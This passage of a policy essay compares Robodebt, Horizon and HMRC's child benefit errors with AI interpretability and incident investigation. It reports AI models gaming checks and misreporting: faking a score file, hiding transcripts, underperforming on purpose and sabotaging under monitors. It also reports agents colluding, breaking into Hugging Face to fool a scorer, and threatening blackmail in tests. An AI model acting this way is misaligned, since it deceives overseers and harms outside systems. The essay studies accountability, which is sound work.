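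*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain summary of its research paper, describes two uses that would matter to an auditor. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the company asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. As the model typed the false figures, the researchers' interpretability lens showed "manipulation". In another test, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked as an email assistant and found evidence that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. A regulator who saw only the original test result would have judged the model too favourably.

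The lens can only name concepts that fit into a single word or word-piece, and the patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Routine processing mostly doesn't use them. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the language of a Spanish passage as French but went on writing in fluent Spanish. A benefits model that had learned to spread yearly pay evenly might also do so routinely, without "average" ever appearing in the lens.

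Anthropic invited outside comments, published as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reported there that his team had reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download and inspect. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting what to investigate, but to produce many false positives, either because the method is flawed or because people misread it. He would not be surprised if it didn't help in a given investigation.

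### How reliable could these methods become?

Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably find a wide range of problems in even a very advanced model. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on researchers achieving this within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Much of his argument is about deception. He thinks a model's outward behaviour cannot settle whether it is honest, because a model that lies to its developer can also lie when questioned.

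Nanda used to find this reasoning convincing. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he accepts that faking internal processing looks harder than faking an answer, but thinks people who rely on this forget how error-prone their own tools are. Without a breakthrough, he doubts that either internal or external methods can give very high confidence about a system much cleverer than its examiners. He suggests that "highly reliable" would mean roughly 99.9%. He would combine the two kinds of methods because they are likely to fail in different ways. An examiner might also ask many copies of a model the same question and look for inconsistencies, or have a second model check its reasoning for suspicious plans. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

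Their disagreement matters less for welfare debts than for the dangers they mainly have in mind. Robodebt's software could not deliberately hide its averaging, and a tool that could never be trusted to expose a scheming AI might still find a crude assumption about pay. Nanda's doubts do apply when a scan finds nothing wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of 100,000 decisions rest on an improper assumption, and that a scan catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 700 bad decisions and 4,950 good ones, so about one flag in eight would be right. The flags would be a good way to choose files to check against payslips, since random checks would find one bad decision in a hundred, but they would be poor proof at a hearing. The scan would also miss 300 bad decisions, and the agency could tell the people affected that its software had been examined and cleared.

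### What a claimant, a court or a regulator would receive

Suppose a benefits agency rents a language model to read claimants' files, and the model recommends refusing a claim. The table shows what the developer could supply.

| Evidence | What an outsider needs to check it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning the model wrote before its answer | A complete and unaltered record | The model may have reached its answer in another way |
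| Features, circuits or J-lens readings | The model's weights (the numbers set in training) and an expert | Someone chooses which readings to show and what they mean |
| A report of tests before release | Permission to repeat the tests | The model may behave differently when it detects a test |
| The model's answer with one fact changed | Permission to run the same version of the model | It shows which facts matter, but not whether they should |

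A claimant could read the written reasoning without any training, so it is the item most likely to reach one, but it may not describe what actually happened. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who contributed to the commentary, cite earlier work from the same group in which a model was asked how it had added two numbers and gave a description that had little to do with its actual method. New York's DNA laboratory also published a method that its program did not follow. If a language model wrote refusal letters explaining its own decisions, thousands of them could have the same defect, each with a different plausible story.

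J-lens readings are closer to the events, but there are far too many of them. For a file of 2,000 word-pieces, with 50 layers and the top ten words at each, the lens gives a million words. The developer's lawyer could quote "incomplete" and the claimant's lawyer could quote "immigrant", and both quotes would be accurate. Anthropic itself treats "realistic", which appeared as Opus 4.6 decided to edit the score file, as only a likely sign that the model meant the false data to look plausible.

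To test either lawyer's selection, an expert would need the weights and the exact version of the model that handled the claim. Anthropic released its code and an online demonstration that runs on models with public weights, so anybody can check the method. But nobody outside the company, including the agency, can use that code to check a statement about Claude itself. Like Houston's school district, the agency would be passing on a supplier's result, and it would know only about the faults the supplier chose to disclose.

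A court could get round this by appointing an expert to work on the developer's premises, or a regulator could require developers to keep old versions of their models and rerun disputed cases. Amodei thought the science too young for governments to require particular tests, and proposed instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. A regulator would then learn that a company had scanned its model, but this would not help the claimant find out why she was refused.

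Developers also have commercial reasons to produce explanations. Amodei points out that the law requires lenders to explain some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, which stops them from using models nobody can explain. Anthropic intends to sell interpretability in industries where such explanations are valuable. That could be good for borrowers, if the explanations are true and a borrower can test them. But the inability to explain a score also helped Houston's teachers win. If a supplier can attach a legally sufficient explanation to every output, that removes a lender's main reason not to use the model and a rejected borrower's easiest argument against it.

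Developers have so far been more open than Fujitsu was. Anthropic published the findings about faked data and blackmail, even though they reflect badly on its models. But those findings came from tests, and Anthropic was not relying on the same outputs to collect money from anyone, whereas the Post Office was doing that with Horizon's figures when it kept quiet about the system's faults.

### Six days inside OpenAI

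In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to account for its AI agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had written, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its own staff and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research.

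OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were mistakenly impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for each other in a store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there.

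Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flags. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had got a flag the wrong way. Hundreds of them therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on the check that worried them.

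Hugging Face's staff reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions from its own logs. Those logs could establish that somebody had attacked it, but a record of commands would not have shown why. METR could give a motive because about 1,300 transcripts included the agents' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they wrote as they worked. These showed that agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

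The first set of about 285 transcripts was inadequate because OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR raised the problem in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for use of the message board. To test how complete the new set was, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps or stopped early, so METR believes it saw only a bit over 90% of what agents did there. The investigators learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent. Jason Coyne also needed several rounds of documents in the Horizon litigation, but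 the Post Office resisted each round, and the last arrived after the trial.

METR published on 26 August, less than seven weeks after the attack began. As a result of the attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of its newest models' reasoning, and it said in August that a significant number of its internal workloads for training and testing those models would stay paused until they met stricter security rules.

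This is better than anything Robodebt's recipients or the postmasters got for years, and reading the model's reasoning contributed a great deal to it. There are still reasons for caution about how independent the account was:

- OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions. The investigators did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or whether the planned repairs would succeed.
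- OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, and limited the published extracts of raw reasoning to thirty. METR says that the company held back nothing important to its conclusions without the report saying so.
- METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits to bearing in mind that its wording might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, although it stands by its findings.

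The records were less reliable than Fujitsu's tickets. Agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts, and had succeeded in parts of about 7% of those METR evaluated, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. But agents had gained control of the computers that held the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the messages only on the 20th, so METR could not rule out later changes.

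The investigators could not read everything, either. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that took some time to notice. About a tenth of the transcripts in the larger set came from agents running the same model. METR could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may have been the safest choice, but it meant nobody outside the company could rerun the model's decisions.

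### What Robodebt and Horizon lacked

| | Hugging Face | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed | A technology company, and OpenAI itself | Welfare recipients | Postmasters |
| What they could prove alone | An intrusion, from their own logs | Little without old payslips | Little without other branches' records |
| What the institution gained from the error | Nothing | Budget savings | Repayments and convictions |
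| How outsiders got the internal records | By invitation, within weeks | By compulsion, after the scheme had ended | By litigation, after years of refusals |
| Time from first harm to a full independent account | Under seven weeks | About eight years | About 20 years |

The third row probably accounts for most of the difference. The agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems, so the company needed to understand what had happened to protect itself, whereas for Human Services, understanding averaging properly meant giving up its promised savings. The explanation spread quickly at OpenAI because it was useful to the people who had the records.

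Hugging Face also had nothing to prove about the agents, because their reasoning did not affect whether an intrusion had occurred. Nobody could suggest that the company had made the entries in its logs by mistake. A postmaster, by contrast, had to persuade a court that a plausible figure was false before anybody would look for a cause. A company with its own engineers is also much easier to believe than a postmaster, although nothing METR published shows that Hugging Face's standing persuaded OpenAI to give outsiders access.

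Investigations like this one are also expensive. The computing credits alone cost well over a hundred times Deanna Amato's debt. Nobody will spend that much on one benefit refusal, so the method suits faults that affect thousands of people, and someone has to suspect such a fault before an investigation starts.

METR had already proposed a fuller inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it would trace misconduct to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. This could take weeks or months and would need deep access, which would still depend on the developer's agreement. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the report's copy on the forum LessWrong, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates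 transport accidents. The commenter suggested that legislation should require companies to grant both if they refused and the incident was severe enough. Australia's Royal Commission had powers of that sort.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to read

Eight days after METR published, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

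In most of these tests, OpenAI had instructed Astra to hide. It found the model less likely than its predecessor to break security rules when left to itself, and saw no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text. So the results show what Astra can do under pressure, not what it usually does. OpenAI still concluded that auditors would need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Its own researchers had helped write a 2025 paper that called such reading valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

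Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that some outside experts worried more about what would come next. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass a model's internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more work between one written word and the next. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

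Without such a standard, an investigator in METR's position might get a complete set of transcripts and still be unable to say why the agents acted as they did. Tools that examine a model's internals, such as the J-lens, could provide part of the explanation, but they need the model's weights. METR had the transcripts but never had the main model's weights.

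## How much can two scandals prove about explanation?

One could argue from Robodebt and Horizon that making AI easier to explain will not get its errors corrected. Anyone could follow Robodebt's method, and Fujitsu's engineers had explained many of Horizon's faults in writing, yet both systems kept their authority for years.

One counterexample is enough to show that explainability does not guarantee that institutions will correct their systems. The stronger conclusion, that explainability makes little difference to how often they do, requires comparing correction rates for explainable and opaque systems in similar circumstances. Neither rate can be estimated from Robodebt and Horizon, which became famous because nobody corrected them. Amodei's hopes for interpretability could still be justified if the first conclusion is true, but not if the second is.

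Even the weak conclusion is narrower than it looks, because Robodebt's letters left out averaging and the Post Office kept the error log from its postmasters. Both cases show that it isn't enough for somebody to be able to explain a system, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when an institution gives its reason to everyone affected at the time. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), did something close to that in 2025.

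### The child benefit suspensions

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. To find claimants who had moved abroad, it compared its records with Home Office travel data. The flaw in this check is as easy to explain as Robodebt's. The data included people who had booked a flight but never boarded, and it missed the return of anyone who flew out and came home by ferry, train or the Irish land border, so people who still lived in the UK could appear to have emigrated.

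HMRC knew that the travel data could not settle where anyone lived, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's National Audit Office. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped people who still had a job in the UK. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, who lacked the experience to do this. In May 2025, a workshop of operational and policy staff decided to leave the check until the end of each enquiry. HMRC realised only after the rollout had begun that it covered five years of travel instead of one.

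The scheme then went wrong and came to a halt within three months:

- **Early August 2025:** HMRC began opening a few hundred enquiries a week, and stopped each family's payments immediately.
- **Mid-September:** It scaled up, eventually to more than 5,000 new enquiries a week.
- **Mid-October:** Calls from claimants, press reports and MPs alerted it to the problem.
- **End of October:** It stopped opening enquiries, having suspended 23,794 claims, and began checking all of them against payroll records.
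- **Mid-November:** It had restored 5,327 payments on the strength of those records.
- **End of March 2026:** It had completed 99% of the cases.

About 59% of the claimants turned out to be eligible or had payroll records suggesting that they still worked in the UK. Another 38% were ineligible, and the rest of the cases remained open.

When HMRC stopped people's Child Benefit, it told them why, which gave them a clue to the mistake. Casual workers who received Robodebt letters had no comparable clue. *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, from the Northern Irish news site The Detail, quotes a letter telling a Belfast mother that she "left the UK on 19 May 2025 and travelled to Italy" and that HMRC had no record of her return. She had flown home through Dublin, so she could see where the mistake lay. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* reported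 that another mother had been in hospital with sepsis on the day of the flight she supposedly took.

These families knew the reason but still had to prove it wrong. HMRC asked for travel tickets, bank statements and letters from a school and a doctor. Anyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area got a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC sped things up by using records it already held and letting other claimants confirm their eligibility by phone. The Audit Office thinks the phone calls probably lowered the standard of proof, so some ineligible people may have kept their payments.

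The call figures make HMRC's correction look less quick. In the week of 11 August, HMRC had 871 open cases and handled 85 calls about them, a rate of 10%. In the week of 13 October, it had 16,850 cases and handled 2,156 calls, a rate of 13%. Claimants were calling at a similar rate in August, but HMRC reacted only when there were 25 times as many calls. A fault that affected a few hundred families might have lasted much longer.

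For some families it was slow in any case. Roughly 1,000 eligible claimants were still waiting for a decision at the end of December. HMRC could not say how long it had taken on average to restore payments. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC says its staff, rather than software, decided to suspend each claim, but without the payroll check they had little besides the data match to go on.

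### Faults that never become scandals

A list of scandals leaves out most of the simple faults that institutions corrected quickly. A clerk who fixes a wrong formula the same afternoon leaves nothing to study. The HMRC travel data case produced an audit report and some bad press because HMRC backed down. If HMRC had defended the data for four years, the case would now be cited alongside Robodebt as proof that simple systems resist correction.

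It also leaves out faults in opaque systems that nobody has noticed. The first omission makes simple systems look harder to correct than they are, and the second makes opaque systems look easier to correct than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Simple faults outside the famous cases are not always fixed quickly either. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wrongly recorded 26,000 people as having been overpaid carer's allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone, and pursued some of them for debts. The cause was flawed guidance, which officials could read. In *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee blamed a lack of concerted leadership for letting the problem persist. The department must now review 200,000 cases, which it expects to take around two years. The carers and the child benefit families had trouble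 with the same government over similarly simple faults, but the outcomes were very different.

### Power, money and distrust

HMRC differed from Robodebt's managers and the Post Office in other ways besides its letters, and any of those differences might explain why it changed course.

HMRC could correct its error at little cost. It had projected gross savings of £366 million over five years, and nearly four in ten of the suspended claims were ineligible. It could release the others and keep the scheme. HMRC restarted it in March 2026 with the payroll check restored and a month's notice before any suspension, and still estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. Human Services did not have that option because its promised savings disappeared without averaging.

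The people affected also had different amounts of power. Child Benefit families noticed at once when they lost a regular payment, and MPs and journalists were asking questions within weeks. Many Robodebt recipients had already left the benefit system, and postmasters were challenging the organisation that prosecuted them.

Distrust also limits what an explanation can achieve. Murray and colleagues trace Robodebt to a political culture that cast the responsible minister as a "welfare cop" and recipients as potential cheats. An official who sees recipients that way will discount a good explanation. Suppose an official hears a plausible account of how the software went wrong, and innocent people are four times as likely as guilty ones to be able to give it. An official who initially thought that half of complainants were innocent would now put the chance that this one is innocent at 80%. An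 official who started at 5% would rise to only about 17%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same explanation can persuade one reviewer and not another.

These factors could be hiding a real benefit of simplicity. Robodebt might have lasted even longer had its method been harder to follow, but the government's stake in the savings may have outweighed whatever help the simplicity gave. Carney cites Maarten Bouwmeester, who studied failures of accountability for automated welfare systems in several countries. Bouwmeester lists a lack of transparency as a cause, alongside political pressure for tougher conditions, weak democratic control during the systems' design, officials' and politicians' limited interest in scrutinising algorithms, complicated routes to redress and a shortage of legal aid.

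A fair test would keep the government, the stakes and the claimants the same and change only the software. Australia's tool for sorting jobseekers into employment services comes close. It is a decades-old logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns weighted answers into a probability. The government has never disclosed which data it uses or how often it is wrong, and staff do not routinely override it. The tool was still in use in May 2026, more than six years after averaging ended. Its survival fits the idea that opacity protects a system, but people also cannot appeal its results, and without error rates nobody can tell whether it deserved to be overturned.

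### If Robodebt had been opaque

Carney doubts that the old system of review would have stopped either of his imaginary schemes, the lawful Robodebt or the one built on a learned model, without a change of government. Voters re-elected the government responsible for the real Robodebt in May 2019, while the scheme was running, and it stayed in office until May 2022, two and a half years after averaging ended.

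Carney's comparison isolates the effect of the law better than the effect of opacity. His hypothetical lawful Robodebt differs from the real one only in its legality, so if it would have survived, illegality was decisive. His scheme with a learned model uses different software, but he does not say whether it would also have been unlawful. The most important case for explainability is an opaque scheme that breaks the same law.

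Robodebt would probably have been harder to attack at several points if it had used a learned model. Peter Hanks could explain in a speech why the law did not allow income averaging because he knew the department was doing it. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned her superiors, also relied on seeing how the process worked. With a learned model, both would have needed someone to establish how it used a person's income before they could say what was wrong.

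Other parts of the story would have changed very little. The department did not need to understand the method to compare its results with manual calculations in 2014, and that comparison would have revealed a bad model as readily as bad arithmetic. Employers' pay records and the burden of proof would also have counted against a false debt, whatever software produced it.

A model trained on real fortnightly pay would have learned that casual workers have uneven incomes, and it would probably have raised fewer false debts. That would have been better for most people, but those who still received false debts would have had a smaller class action and less public anger to help them.

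### Multiplying the steps

The earlier example gave each step of a challenge a 70% chance of success, but Robodebt's recipients faced much worse odds. The chance that one of them got a wrong debt reversed was roughly:

P = k × e × v × r

Here k is the chance of learning that software was involved, e is the chance of then learning why it decided as it did, v is the chance of getting evidence against the decision, and r is the chance of reaching a body that reverses it. The table uses invented values, chosen to make the starting point resemble Robodebt, where about one debt in 2,000 reached external review.

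| Scenario | k | e | v | r | Chance of reversal | Reversals among 794,000 debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 20% | 30% | 2% | 0.06% | about 480 |
| Everyone who knows about the software learns why | 50% | 100% | 30% | 2% | 0.3% | about 2,400 |
| Review is five times easier to reach | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 0.3% | about 2,400 |
| Everyone learns why, and this doubles their chance of getting evidence | 50% | 100% | 60% | 2% | 0.6% | about 4,800 |

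A perfect explanation multiplies the number of reversals by five but still leaves 99.7% of the debts standing. That is the most it can do by itself, because e cannot exceed 100%. It helps even less where most people already know the reason, as they did in the child benefit case. Even if an explanation also helps with later steps, as the last row assumes, fewer than 1% of the debts are reversed.

The multiplication breaks down when one person's win can correct the whole system. Suppose that each reversal has a chance q of leading to system-wide correction, independently of the others. After n reversals, the chance that at least one has done so is

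1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that any one reversal leads to correction of the whole system, is one in 1,000, the starting figure of 480 reversals gives a 38% chance of correction, and 2,400 reversals give a 91% chance. An explanation that hardly changes any one recipient's chance of a reversal could then make correction of the system very likely. If q is one in 100,000, the same increase in reversals raises the chance of correction only from about 0.5% to 2.4%.

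We cannot tell from Robodebt's record which value is closer. The department lost 431 tribunal cases and kept averaging, but if q were one in 1,000, there would be a 65% chance of that happening. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the same department responded to every ruling. While its policy was to lose quietly, the 400th defeat was no more likely to make it stop than the first.

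The case that brought the scheme down needed one client and one legal service with money to sue, so an explanation had to reach those lawyers, not 526,000 people. Hanks had made the legal argument publicly 19 months before Victoria Legal Aid filed Madeleine Masterton's case. During that time, the scheme's opponents lacked a lawsuit that the government could not settle or suppress. The child benefit families did not need to sue, because HMRC corrected the system before anyone had to win a test case.

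### Human decisions, procedure and readable models

People chose Robodebt's averaging method and defended it, but the scheme's scale was part of the harm. Some people think it is a mistake to look for lessons about AI here. *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) reports the view of Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, that the scheme was "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". By Carney's figures, staff had dealt with about 20,000 debts a year by hand, and the automated scheme reached that number in a week. At the manual pace, 794,000 debts would have taken about 40 years.

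Van den Hengel goes further, saying that Robodebt would never have happened with AI because AI has no ideology. But he also says that AI programs do what people ask of them, which undercuts the claim. A government that wanted A$1.7 billion in savings could have asked a learned model to find them.

Monika Zalnieriute, in *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State* (2023), begins with Robodebt and COMPAS as examples of abuse of power. She thinks efforts to control such systems have failed because they rely too heavily on procedural safeguards, a habit she calls "procedural fetishism". Arkansas is her best support among the American cases, because the state had its home-care algorithm running again within a week of losing in court over inadequate notice. Carney's lawful Robodebt would have been another example, since it would have met the legal requirements and still produced wrong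 debts. Houston is a counterexample, because teachers there got rid of their ratings with a purely procedural argument. That argument seems to have worked because the district could not find a contractor able to meet the standard, whereas Arkansas could comply easily.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a related case about algorithmic accountability in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that seeing inside a system achieves little for people who have no power to act on what they see, and that transparency leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. They also warn that an organisation can disclose so much that the important part is hard to find. The Post Office's late delivery of 218,000 tickets had that effect, whether or not anyone intended it. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people, institutions and software together instead of only looking inside the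 program. Horizon supports them up to a point, since the log had existed for years without helping any postmaster. But once the claimants could force the Post Office to hand it over, their expert won the argument about the faults by looking inside the system.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defends simple models most directly, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of a complex model is only an approximation, because if it matched the model exactly, nobody would need the model. She wants institutions to use a readable model from the start, and says that for many high-stakes problems this sacrifices little or no accuracy. In one of her examples, which uses data from Florida, three rules predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two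 years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three.

With rules like these, Eric Loomis could have seen that his long record put him in the high-risk group, and objected that the rule ignored what his offences were. A court might have answered, as Judge Smith did in Houston, that governments may use blunt tools, but Loomis would at least have been arguing about the reason for his score.

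Robodebt does not refute Rudin, because she never claimed that a readable model was enough. She asks for accuracy as well, which averaging lacked.
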